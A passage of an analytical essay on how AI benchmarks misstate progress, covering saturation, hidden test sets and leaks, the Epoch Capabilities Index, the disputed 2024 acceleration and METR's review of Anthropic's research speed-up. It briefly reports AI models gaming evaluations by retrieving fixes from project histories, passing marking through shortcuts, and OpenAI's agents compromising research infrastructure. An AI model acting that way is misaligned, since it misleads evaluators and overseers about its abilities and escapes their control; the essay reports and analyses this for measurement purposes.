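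*SE* is the expected noise in the gap between the two scores. The index is 1 when the models tie and approaches 0 when the gap is large compared with the noise. Akhtar and colleagues counted a benchmark as saturated if its index was 0.7 or above, and 29 of the 60 met that threshold. The 52 public benchmarks and the 8 private ones had similar index scores.

The formula divides by √*n*, whereas the usual formula for sampling error divides by *n*, so it treats a test of 400 questions as if it had 20. Suppose the best model scores 80% and the fifth best 75%. On a 400-question test, the √*n* formula gives an index of 0.87, which counts as saturated, while the usual formula would give 0.06. With the same scores on a 10,000-question test, the √*n* formula gives 0.49. The researchers' finding that larger tests are less saturated is therefore partly a result of how the index is calculated.

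The result for private tests is weak evidence, partly because eight benchmarks are too few to rule out a moderate benefit from secrecy. More importantly, a benchmark can saturate without its scores being inflated. If models truly master a hidden test, their scores will bunch together near the top. A leak that helped only one company's models could spread the top scores out and make a benchmark look less saturated. Akhtar and colleagues' data therefore suggest that secrecy does little to extend a benchmark's life, but can't show whether hidden tests give less inflated scores.

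They suspect that secrecy fails to prevent saturation because developers learn what kind of questions a test contains, even without seeing the questions. That fits the evidence on practice environments. But their data can't separate this effect from ordinary progress because they include only one snapshot of each leaderboard. Even the effect of age was small. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those over five years old, and the index's trend with age was not statistically significant.

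### An index with more hidden tests

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, has increasingly used hidden questions in its widely quoted Intelligence Index. In September 2026, it said it had added more private test sets "to prevent gaming" (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Private test sets or hidden answers account for 60% of the weight in version 5, released on 28 October, according to IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026).

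A 60% share of the weight isn't the same as 60% of the questions, because Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives 40 private physics problems the same 10% weight as HLE-Diamond, a revised Humanity's Last Exam with 1,000 public questions.

The change hurt open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The scores of Chinese open models fell by tens of per cent overnight, according to Hospodářské noviny's *Google má opět nejlepší AI na světě*. The best open model had been 3 points behind the leader on version 4.3 but was 12 points behind on version 5, where Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46. Moonshot had not yet released Kimi's weights, and the best models with released weights scored only 32.

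IT之家 concludes that the new index removed points that developers had gained by optimising for public questions. Its own figures don't support this very well, because the gaps it finds most striking are on tests whose questions are public. Kimi scored 37% on HLE-Diamond, compared with 68% for Opus 5.5, and 34% on Terminal-Bench-Science, compared with 63% for GPT-6 Astra. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which is also public, Kimi had the highest score of all.

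When Artificial Analysis increased the share of private tests in its index, it also changed the mix of tasks. It removed four tests, including its long-document test and one based on OpenAI's collection of office tasks, and added others in coding and science. The open models may simply be worse at the new tasks. To isolate the effect of secrecy, Artificial Analysis would have to publish scores for the same models on public and private questions of the same type and difficulty.

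The new method also did not cause every change at the top. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports that Google's newly released model took first place with 59 points, one more than Opus 5.5.

### How a hidden test can leak

Anyone who tests a commercial model through its developer's service has to send the questions to the developer's servers. The developer doesn't receive the answer key, but its staff or a stronger model could work out many of the answers. Evaluators can ask for a contract that forbids the developer from storing the questions, or they can run the model on their own machines if its weights are available.

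In October 2026 a commentator known online as Binkg accused the Chinese company MiniMax of exploiting this weakness in AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test by Artificial Analysis that then had about 6,000 questions, 600 of them public. Binkg wondered how MiniMax M3.1 Flash had suddenly become so good at the test. The accusation is unproven, and the TecnoAndroid (2026) article reporting it contains no reply from MiniMax.

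Binkg theorizes that MiniMax captured the questions when Artificial Analysis tested an earlier model, M3, and then trained M3.1 Flash on them. The dates make this possible. MiniMax offered M3 through its own service from 1 June, but the weights weren't available until 12 June. Artificial Analysis published its results on 4 June, so it had to run its tests on MiniMax's servers, where MiniMax could have picked out the distinctive questions from other traffic.

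As a check, Binkg slightly altered a question so that the correct answer changed. Every other model tested reportedly gave the new answer, but M3.1 Flash gave the old one, even at its highest effort setting. This suggests M3.1 Flash had memorised the question. However, Binkg used one of the published questions, which MiniMax could have found online, so the experiment is evidence of contamination but not of intercepted questions. A single question is also a very small sample.

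The accusation also can't easily explain all of M3.1 Flash's 13-point lead over M3 on the Intelligence Index. AA-Omniscience made up 15% of the index, so even a 40-point improvement on both of its parts would have added only 6 points.

The weakness is real, though, and it also affects ARC Prize's semi-private tasks. Such leaks would distort the trend as well as individual scores. A company's first submitted model can't have trained on captured questions, but later ones can, so the company's progress would look faster than it is.

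Replacing questions limits the damage from leaks. Version 5 of the index uses a revised AA-Omniscience with 3,000 questions. Artificial Analysis removed the 600 published questions and those that had become too easy, and added new ones. If MiniMax did capture the old hidden questions, any that remain in the test are still compromised.

### Collecting fresh questions

A test doesn't need to be secret if its questions didn't exist when developers trained their models. LiveBench, launched in 2024, draws on recent material such as mathematics competitions, news articles and scientific papers, and adds new questions regularly. LiveCodeBench collects problems from the programming sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces and records when each appeared, so an evaluator can score a model using only problems published after its training data ends. SWE-bench-Live and SWE-rebench continually turn recent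 bug reports from open-source projects into software tasks.

Fresh questions protect well against memorised answers, but only for models trained before the questions appeared, so evaluators need a steady supply. When models have different training cutoffs, evaluators can test each one on all the problems published since its own cutoff, but then the models are scored on different problems. They can instead test every model on only the newest problems, which makes the test smaller and noisier. Suppose 400 problems appeared in the past year and 100 of them in the past three months. For a model that solves half, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points on the full year's problems and 5 on the newest.

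Fresh questions also don't prevent practice on older questions of the same type, or stop a model with web access from looking up answers during the test. Automatic collection makes faulty tasks more likely, because people may not have checked each one by hand. OpenAI found serious faults even in SWE-bench Verified, which engineers had reviewed.

Fresh problems also don't stop a benchmark from becoming too easy, because once models get good enough, they will solve new problems of the same difficulty too. In January 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced LiveCodeBench and two other tests in its index, and the results were less saturated, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark*.

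### Rewriting the test against new models

Dynabench, a platform that Facebook's AI researchers launched in 2020, was an early attempt to make a test that stays hard as models improve. As with Adversarial NLI, people wrote questions to fool a current model, and other people checked the ones that succeeded. The researchers could then train a better model and start another round against it.

Akhtar and colleagues suggest that such updates resist saturation because developers can't keep optimising for a fixed target. That is reasonable, but Dynabench has the biases of adversarial filtering, and each new round reintroduces them. If the writers fool the best model about equally often in every round, a chart of each round's first score will stay flat, and a forecaster will see no progress even though AI is improving.

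### What happens to the trend line

Changing the questions may make each score less biased but the series less useful for tracking progress. Artificial Analysis used nine numbered versions of its index between January and November 2026. When it introduced version 4.0, the highest score was 50, compared with 73 on the previous version. Read as a single series, those scores would appear to show a large fall in ability.

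Even a small change in one test can alter both the level and the slope of a model's scores. For version 5, Artificial Analysis dropped 30 of the 70 problems in its physics test, CritPt v2, because seven leading models had solved them in all five attempts. Suppose another model solves those 30 and 20 of the remaining 40. Its score falls from 71% to 50%. Each extra problem it solves then adds 2.5 points instead of 1.4, so its progress also looks faster.

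Scores can change even when the questions don't. In 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced several of the AI models that mark answers. It also raised the time limit for running code in one programming test from 60 to 300 seconds, because slow but correct solutions had been failing.

Running some of the same models on the old and new versions shows how scores on the two are related. Suppose two models score 60% and 73% on the old version, and 40% and 50% on the new one. Thirteen points on the old version then correspond to ten on the new one. A later model that scores 62% on the new version would have scored about 89% on the old one. With only the stronger of the two models in common, the forecaster could do no better than add 23 points, which gives 85%. (This simple conversion breaks down near 100%, and statistical methods that combine many models and tests handle it better. Artificial Analysis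 now publishes a separate Progress Index of this kind for comparing models released years apart.)

Keeping some old questions in the new version can serve the same purpose, but developers have had the longest time to learn them. If recent models were trained on those questions, the forecaster will overestimate how much AI has improved. Testing old models on the new version is safer, because a model that a developer finished training last year can't have learned questions written this year. However, the evaluator needs continued access to exactly the same model, with the same settings.

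## Can many benchmarks be combined into one unbiased scale?

If two models have taken both an old and a new version of a test, a forecaster can roughly convert scores on one version into scores on the other. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) extends this idea to dozens of benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, explains the method.

### From scores to ability

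The method explains each score with three numbers:

score = σ(a × (C − D))

*C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is its discrimination, or how sharply the score rises with ability. σ is the logistic curve, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

Turning the formula round gives a model's ability from its score *s*:

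C = D + ln(s/(1 − s)) / a

Suppose two models score 88% and 27% on a benchmark with discrimination *a* = 1. The stronger model is 2 units above the benchmark's difficulty and the weaker one is 1 unit below it, so they are 3 units apart. If *a* is really 2, the same scores put them only 1.5 units apart. The same rise in scores can therefore represent different amounts of progress, depending on the benchmark's discrimination.

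The formula can also compare models that never took the same test. If *a* is 1 for both tests, an older model that scores 73% on an old test is 1 unit above that test's difficulty. A third model took both the old test and a new one. It scored 88% on the old test, which puts it 2 units above that test's difficulty, and 27% on the new test, which puts it 1 unit below. The new test is therefore 3 units harder than the old one, so a newer model that scores 50% on the new test is 2 units ahead of the older model.

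A computer estimates the abilities, difficulties and discriminations together by finding the values that best reproduce the known scores. A small penalty on extreme values, called regularisation, keeps sparse data from producing wild estimates. The paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which cover only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty, for example, would not change the predicted scores. Epoch AI fixes the zero and the unit by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch says a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, though other things people care about may not rise in proportion to it. When the index launched, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon.

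Ordinary item response theory uses results on individual questions, but the ECI uses each benchmark's average score because question-level results often aren't available. As a result, splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would make its questions count about twice as much. A field with many similar benchmarks can gain weight in the same way.

### What combining benchmarks corrects

Combining benchmarks largely solves the problem of saturation. When the best models approach 100% on one test, differences between them still show up on harder tests, and the formula puts all the tests on the same scale.

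Combining benchmarks also makes very low starting scores less misleading. If a model scores 3% on a new test but does well on others, the fit attributes the low score to the test's difficulty. This helps with adversarially filtered benchmarks, whose makers chose questions that models failed. But when few models have done well on a new benchmark, the fit tends to overestimate its difficulty, and the next model to do well may be rated too highly until more results come in.

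Selective reporting also biases a combined scale less. Epoch uses some scores from developers' announcements, which may be cherry-picked, but it also runs its own tests and collects results from independent leaderboards. The tests and leaderboards report a model's score whether or not it is flattering. Epoch requires at least four benchmark results before it gives a model an ECI score.

### What the index inherits

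Combining benchmarks can cancel errors that affect only a few of them, but not errors they share. If a laboratory tunes a model for one benchmark out of ten, the other nine limit how much this raises the model's estimated ability. But if laboratories tune their models for the kinds of task that all ten contain, the scores alone can't be used to separate the effect of tuning from ability.

The size of such an error depends on which models had the practice. Practice that lifts a model from 50% to 62% on benchmarks with *a* = 1 is equivalent to a gain of half a unit. If every model had it, the index would not change, because the benchmarks would look easier instead. If only recent models had it, they would seem to have made half a unit of extra progress. The paper estimates that frontier ability rises by 0.55 units a year, so half a unit is about 11 months of progress.

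Epoch acknowledges that developers can optimise for certain benchmarks, which leads the index to overestimate their models. Epoch sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively, so the real gap between open and proprietary models may be wider than the index suggests.

The choice of benchmarks is another shared source of error. Epoch looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used. The last two criteria are sensible for measuring current models, but they favour tests that laboratories already watch and that models have partly mastered. The paper says its set probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and that benchmarks in general lack realism and cover only part of economically useful work. Many scores from outside sources also come from different scaffolds.

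Faulty questions cause an error in the other direction. Suppose a benchmark with *a* = 1 has wrong answer keys for 5% of its questions, so that correct answers to those questions count as mistakes. One model can solve 98% of the questions and a better one 99.5%. With correct keys, they would be about 1.4 units apart. With the faulty keys, they score 93.1% and 94.5%, which the formula converts to a gap of only about 0.25 units. Real progress near the ceiling almost disappears unless harder benchmarks reveal it.

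### Is there a single ability to measure?

The method assumes that one number can describe a model's ability. The researchers admit that this isn't literally true and made the assumption for simplicity. The method's predictions explained 81% of the variation in scores on average for benchmarks with more than 40 results, and 71% for those with more than 25.

Epoch AI also compared how different benchmarks rank the same models. The median rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings. Benchmarks from different fields agreed almost as well as benchmarks from the same field.

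These correlations are partly a result of time, since a model from 2025 will score higher than one from 2019 on almost any benchmark. In the same way, shoe size and vocabulary are strongly correlated among children of all ages because both increase with age, but shoe size is a poor predictor of vocabulary in a class of ten-year-olds. Epoch points out that rankings may differ more between benchmarks that cover a narrow range of dates. High correlations over six years are therefore weak evidence that a single number can describe the differences between this year's models.

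Those differences follow a pattern. Anthropic's Claude models do better than their overall ability predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images. Google's Gemini models do better than predicted on GeoBench, and Gemini 2.0 Flash does worse than predicted on SWE-bench Verified. The paper also cites an analysis by Greg Burnham of Epoch, who found that two dimensions explain most of the variation in benchmark scores. One is close to general ability, and he called the other "Claudiness", a profile of strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

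A single score is still useful for comparing models that are years apart. It is less reliable for comparing the latest models of two companies, because the result depends on how many coding and vision tests the score includes. It can also shift when new data arrive. One forecaster added four newer benchmarks to the index and used eight models to relate the extended index to METR's time horizons. Adding data for one more model, Gemini 3.1, substantially changed the results.

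### Did progress speed up in 2024?

The most disputed finding from the index is that the abilities of frontier models began to rise faster in 2024. The researchers fitted two straight lines to these abilities and used a computer to choose where the lines met, which was in April 2024. Ability rose by 0.35 units a year before that date and 0.69 units a year after it, or 1.95 times as fast.

The researchers also tested the method's reliability on simulated data. When progress doubled in speed, the method usually detected the change within two or three months. But it also reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average when progress was steady, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the series. The historical result falls just short of the threshold of 2 that the researchers had set for declaring an acceleration, and on its own it is suggestive but far from conclusive.

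METR's time horizons seem to support it. Kwa and colleagues had found that the doubling time might have fallen from seven months to four in 2024, a 1.75-fold speed-up. The paper also found that ability scores predict time horizons well, explaining 85% of the variation in their logarithms.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* checks whether the choice of models matters, using four ways of preparing the data:

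- It takes only models that set a new record on release.
- It takes the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, leaving out minor variants.
- It gives each day the best score so far.
- It also gives each day a score, but draws a straight line between one record and the next.

The main conclusions held for all four ways of drawing the line. Choosing numbered releases avoids selecting models for their lucky scores, and the straight lines between records prevent a flurry of small releases from looking like faster progress. These are good checks on how the line is drawn, but they don't test the scale itself, because all four use the same ability scores.

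Epoch therefore looked at other measures and found the same acceleration in time horizons and in a group of mathematics benchmarks, but not in WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks.

### The argument that the tests changed

One critic of both measures thinks the acceleration may be an artefact. Benchmarks are "endogenous", meaning that they depend on the models they measure, because designers build tests to separate current models from one another and from those expected soon. If the tests change at the same time as the models, it is hard to know which change produced the apparent acceleration.

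The bias could hide either a slowdown or an acceleration in AI progress. If progress slowed but each new benchmark covered a narrower range of ability, scores could keep rising at the usual pace. New benchmarks that covered wider ranges could likewise hide an acceleration. The formula is meant to separate these cases by estimating each benchmark's discrimination.

In the index, benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have about 1.5 times the discrimination (*a*) of earlier ones. The formula already corrects for this difference by dividing by *a*, so a given rise in scores on a more discriminating test counts as a smaller rise in ability. The acceleration is an artefact only to the extent that this correction is wrong or incomplete.

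Regularisation could make the index's adjustment for differences in discrimination incomplete, because it pulls the discrimination estimates closer together. When the critic turned it off, the newer benchmarks had about twice the discrimination of the older ones. If the true ratio is 2 and the index uses 1.5, the index overstates differences in ability on the newer benchmarks by a third. Correcting this would cut the 2024 speed-up from 1.95 to about 1.5. That is a rough upper estimate of the reduction, because the index also uses older benchmarks after 2024 and the ratio of 2 may be inflated by noise that regularisation is meant to suppress.

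The correction also assumes that every benchmark has the same S-shaped curve, apart from its position and steepness. The critic sees no reason why chess puzzles, science questions and coding tasks should all relate to general ability in the same way. If the curves differ, one can stretch some parts of the ability scale and squeeze others while fitting the scores about equally well. This would hardly change the order of the models, but it would change the distances between them, and claims about acceleration depend on those distances.

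A more specific worry is that the index began to measure something different. The first reasoning models arrived in 2024, along with many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the tasks those models do best. This could distort the trend. Suppose that models gain 1 unit in knowledge and 2 units in reasoning every year, and that the benchmarks test only knowledge until 2024 and only reasoning afterwards. If the index treats both kinds of benchmark as equally discriminating, the measured rate of progress doubles in 2024, even though the models are improving at the same rate as before.

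If enough models took both kinds of test, the fit would give the reasoning tests a discrimination of 2 and remove the bend. If only a few did, it might give them 1.5 and leave part of the bend. The higher discrimination of the newer benchmarks is consistent with this explanation, but it would also appear if designers had made tests with a narrower range of difficulty.

### Why time horizons may share the problem

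The critic argues that time horizons have the same weakness, in which case they are not independent support for the acceleration. METR's suite combines very short single-step tasks with HCAST's longer tasks, which need many steps in a row.

A small improvement in accuracy on each step produces a larger improvement on tasks with many steps. If a model's accuracy per step rises from 90% to 95%, its chance of completing ten steps in a row rises from about 35% to about 60%. Steady improvement could therefore have made horizons rise faster once models had mastered single-step tasks and further gains came from longer ones.

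When the critic plots models' average scores on METR's tasks, progress speeds up above about 25%, roughly where the single-step tasks run out. Kwa and colleagues also found a steeper trend when they fit the HCAST tasks alone. On this account, the ECI and the time horizon both switched from simpler to multi-step tests just as models trained for multi-step reasoning appeared, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

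METR has acknowledged a milder version of this problem. It had no rigid rule for choosing tasks when it enlarged its suite in January 2026, and it accepted that the change slightly altered what the horizon measures.

Epoch's other measures fit the critic's account loosely. WeirdML, which showed no acceleration, is a single benchmark, so it didn't change partway through, and its discrimination is fairly low. The mathematics group includes only one benchmark from before 2024, whose discrimination is 30% to 40% lower than the rest. The critic thinks the bend in that group may be smaller than in the full index, as the theory predicts, but admits that this could be wishful thinking. WeirdML's steady rise could equally mean that progress really sped up in mathematics and ordinary coding but not everywhere.

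### Tests that could settle it

A commenter on the critic's argument suggested several ways to test it, and the critic added others:

- Refit the index with different curves and see whether the acceleration survives.
- Score each model only on benchmarks that are older than the model.
- Let a benchmark's discrimination differ between models released before it and models released after it.
- Use only benchmarks with similar discrimination, or only those whose useful range spans the change in 2024.
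- Rate how much multi-step reasoning each benchmark requires, and correct for the change in the mix.

The critic expects the acceleration to survive a change of curve and to shrink only a little on older benchmarks, so passing these tests would not persuade the critic that it is real. Failing one would be much stronger evidence against the acceleration.

Using only older benchmarks is the most direct of these tests, because nobody could have designed them around the model being scored. But older benchmarks are more exposed to leaks and practice, so an acceleration on them could come from growing contamination. The best models also score closer to the ceiling on them, so a lack of acceleration could come from saturation. The test would be most convincing on older benchmarks with private questions and top scores still well below the ceiling.

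One could also simulate steady progress, vary the shapes of the benchmarks' curves and see how large the differences must be to produce a speed-up of 1.95. If slight differences are enough, the index is weak evidence of acceleration. If they must be much larger than any in the real data, the critic's explanation becomes hard to believe.

Part of the dispute would remain even then. Research and engineering may depend more on multi-step reasoning as the work gets harder. If so, an index that shifts towards reasoning tracks the abilities that matter most, and its faster rise is informative even though it no longer measures quite the same thing.

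### Anthropic's speed-up since October 2025

The same questions apply to a finding with larger consequences. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal research between August and October 2026. The company gave it data on training and computing power, scores for unreleased models, and interviews with staff. According to Infobae, METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their rate from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

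The Indian Express reports that the more precise figure of 1.9, measured on Anthropic's version of the ECI (the AECI), has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That range is wide enough to affect a forecast, since progress that took 24 months at the earlier rate would take 16 months at 1.5 times that rate, 13 months at 1.9 times and less than 9 months at 2.8 times.

The choice of baseline also matters, because the baseline period begins almost exactly when the disputed acceleration of 2024 does. If that acceleration was real, Anthropic's recent progress is a second speed-up on top of it, and multiplying the two gives about 3.7 times the pace before 2024. This comparison is rough, because Epoch's figure describes the whole industry's frontier. METR warns that growth between 2023 and 2025 may instead have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration.

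The result also depends on which models are included. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave a speed-up of 1.7, and METR's estimate is higher because it adds newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi accepts that the public models alone could support the view that Claude Mythos Preview was a one-off jump and the pace was otherwise unchanged, but he argues that the unreleased models rule this out.

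Forecasts depend heavily on whether progress jumped once or sped up. If an index normally rises by 10 points a year and one unusually good model adds another 9, that year's progress is 1.9 times the usual rate. If the index then goes back to rising by 10 points a year, a forecast of 19 points a year will be 9 points too high after one year and 18 after two. The internal models are the best evidence against a one-time jump, but three of them finished training within about four months of one another, so they may share a single improvement or the same good fit to the benchmarks.

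The AECI has the weaknesses of the ECI, including its reliance on easily verified tasks, which METR warned about. An index for one company's models can also be skewed by what those models do well. Claude models are unusually strong at coding, so adding more coding benchmarks would make their scores rise faster even if their abilities rose at a constant rate. A company that tracks its progress with an index also has a reason to work on whatever the index contains.

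However, the critic's explanation of the 2024 bend doesn't easily apply to the new speed-up. By October 2025, reasoning models and reasoning benchmarks were already well established, and the best models had long since mastered METR's single-step tasks. A sceptic would need to find another change in the tests at about that time to explain the speed-up away.

METR also looked at evidence beyond the index. It was confident that faster growth in training computation hadn't caused the speed-up. It estimated, with great uncertainty, that about 80% of the speed-up came from using AI in research. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees reported that the newest internal model made them around 12 times as productive. METR gave these polls very little weight, because people answered with little thought and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a whole company by the same factor.

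Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own and accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify. He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

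The answer affects safety policy as well as forecasts, because Anthropic's policy treats a dramatic acceleration of research as a warning sign. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

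Anthropic could make the estimate easier to check without revealing how it trains its models. It could recalculate the speed-up using a fixed set of benchmarks from before October 2025, and again without the coding tests. If the figure stayed near 1.9 both times, changes in the test mix and Claude's strength at coding would be unlikely to explain it. Epoch has published the code for its method, so outsiders can already run this kind of check on the public index.

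## Do the biases, taken together, overstate or understate progress?

People often confuse three questions here:

- Do scores make today's AI look more capable than it is? This is about the level of the trend.
- Does the trend line rise faster than ability does? This is about its slope.
- Do the answers hold for the ability a forecaster cares about? A benchmark may measure short programming tasks accurately and still be a poor guide to running a research project.

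Suppose the best model has a time horizon of 8 hours on a benchmark but only 30 minutes on a company's real jobs, and both double every six months. The benchmark overstates the model's time horizon on those jobs 16-fold but gives the correct growth rate. A forecaster can't learn from either figure whether the model can decide which jobs are worth doing.

### The direction of each bias

In this table, "too high" means that AI looks more capable than it is, and "too steep" means that it seems to improve faster than it does.

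| Bias | Level | Slope | Measured size | Over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiable, self-contained tasks | Too high | Possibly too steep | 8 points less success per extra messiness point | May grow as tasks get longer |
| Human times from newcomers | Too high, compared with insiders | Little known effect | Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers | Unknown |
| Choosing questions that models fail | Too low at launch | Too steep | Filtering cut scores of 80–90% to below 45% in one experiment | Fades, then returns with each new test |
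| Contamination | Too high | Too steep while leaks spread | 0 to 8 points on GSM8K | Grows with a test's age, but affects strong models less |
| Benchmark targeting | Too high | Too steep while preparation increases | 7 points on MMLU, 19 on GSM8K | Fades once most developers practise |
| Shortcuts that pass the marking | Too high if undetected | Unclear | 11 hours or over 270 for GPT-5.6 Sol | No clear trend |
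| Record values | Slightly too high | Slightly too steep | 0.1 to 3.9 points | Grows with the number of close competitors |
| Weak elicitation | Too low | Either direction | None detected on two horizons, threefold on ARC-AGI-3 | Depends on which models evaluators rerun |
| Higher spending per task | Too high for affordable work | Too steep for affordable work | 10% to 30% of the yearly gain | Grows while spending grows |
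| Changing mix of tests in an index | Little effect | Disputed | Might explain part of a 1.95-fold speed-up | Arises when the mix changes |
| Faulty questions | Too low | Too flat | 16% of SWE-bench Verified, about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro | Grows near the ceiling |
| Ceilings | Too low | Too flat | METR's older suite is unreliable above 16 hours | Grows until harder tasks arrive |

These rows can't be added up, because the sizes are in different units and come from different tests and years. But filtering and growing preparation tend to make scores on a new benchmark rise too steeply, while faulty questions and the score ceiling make the rise too flat late in the benchmark's life. Forecasters usually switch to a new benchmark at that late stage, so they probably see more of the steep phase than the flat one. METR and Epoch AI avoid some of this problem by keeping old tests when they add harder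 ones.

### Benchmark horizons and real work

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer Ramez Naam makes the most detailed case that the trends overstate progress. He compares benchmark forecasts with OpenAI and Google data on how well AI agents do tasks from the companies' own researchers. He estimates that the agents' time horizon, the length of task they complete with 80% success, is about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on the ECI are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively, and the forecast in the original *AI 2027* scenario is more than 100 times too long.

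Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. He raised OpenAI's success rates to account for ambiguous or impossible tasks and broken tools. Without this adjustment, the gap would be larger.

These data deserve a lot of weight because people actually wanted the work done, and because much of it is AI research, which is central to forecasts of very rapid progress. METR's weak results on judgment tasks are consistent with them. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by Newsroom America, was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

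However, Naam's factor of 33 compares OpenAI's 16 minutes with an estimated horizon of about 9 hours, not a measured one. The estimate relies on a rule of thumb that every 5 ECI points double the horizon. The longest 80% horizon he cites from METR's chart, for Claude Mythos Preview, is 4 hours, or 15 times OpenAI's figure. Since OpenAI's researchers had newer models by October, the gap for those models may well be larger.

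The two sides may also base their task lengths on people with different levels of expertise. METR timed skilled people who were new to each task, and Naam accepts that an expert in the field might be up to 10 times faster. If OpenAI's task lengths are based on how long its own staff would take, that difference could explain much of the gap. But OpenAI describes the length in its September report only as the "estimated time a human would take to complete the task", and does not say how well that person knows the project.

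Other features of OpenAI's method probably make its agents look better. An AI classifier judged whether each task succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. This favours work that is easy to check, as benchmarks do. OpenAI also counted successes that needed human help, whereas METR's agents work alone. Over half of OpenAI's successful tasks of four to eight hours had at least one intervention. Correcting for these differences would widen the gap.

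### Is the gap growing?

OpenAI's newer figures allow a rough check of Naam's claim about growth. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

METR's logistic curve has two unknowns, so two success rates are enough to fix it. Taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middle of the two ranges gives these horizons:

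| | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

On these figures, the 50% horizon grew almost as fast as in METR's trend, where it doubles every 131 days. The 80% horizon grew far more slowly, as Naam argues. Agents seem to have become much better at long tasks they used to fail, but not much more reliable on short ones.

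The calculation is crude, especially for the 80% horizon, because the curve has to extend from tasks of several hours down to tasks of 16 minutes. Success rates for short tasks would be a better basis. The result still shows that a gap can widen at one success rate and stay nearly constant at another.

OpenAI also warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. If monitoring grew from a quarter to half of a workload made up of these two kinds of task, the overall success rate would rise from 38.5% to 52% with no improvement in the models. OpenAI's September report notes an increase in monitoring and technical help, both of which agents do well. But it also says researchers were handing over longer and more complex tasks,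 which would lower success rates.

The months Naam chose were unusual too. After OpenAI's agents compromised its research infrastructure in July, the company shut down the service it used for training and restored it with tighter restrictions. In August it confined its Astra model to more secure research environments. These changes may have made it harder for agents to succeed. At METR's pace, the horizon would have grown by slightly less than one doubling between June and October, so even a modest disruption could hide that growth.

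There is therefore much stronger evidence that the data overstate how capable AI is than that they overstate how fast it is improving. Agents are clearly less able to do research work at OpenAI than someone would infer from METR's chart, though nobody knows how much of the difference comes from the choice of human completion times.

### Tests that reject good answers

People who think benchmarks understate progress can point to tests that mark correct answers as wrong. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* explains that some tasks were too strict, too vague or misleading because they came from real software projects. A model can therefore write a working fix and still fail.

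Suppose that a share *f* of the tasks rejects every correct answer and that a model would otherwise solve a share *a*. Its score is

score = a × (1 − f)

With *f* at 30%, a rise in ability from 50% to 90% appears as a rise from 35% to 63%. The loss is proportionally larger in log-odds, where the measured gain is 1.15, just over half the true gain of 2.20.

SWE-Bench Pro also has a large error in the other direction. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis dropped the test after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. According to the software vendor Hyrax (2026), Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, later found that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix rather than worked it out in 63% of its successes. When Cursor hid the project history and restricted internet access, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

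The model had looked up the fix for 63% of the 87.1% of tasks it solved, or about 55% of all tasks, but its score fell only 14 points when it could no longer do so. If it still solved the other tasks, it must have solved about three-quarters of the looked-up ones by itself. The share of copied answers therefore greatly overstates how much copying raised the score.

Even the lower score leaves the model's real ability unclear. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 73% may have solved all of the sound tasks and a few broken ones, or it may have passed every broken task and only 61% of the sound ones.

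### Forecasts that were too low

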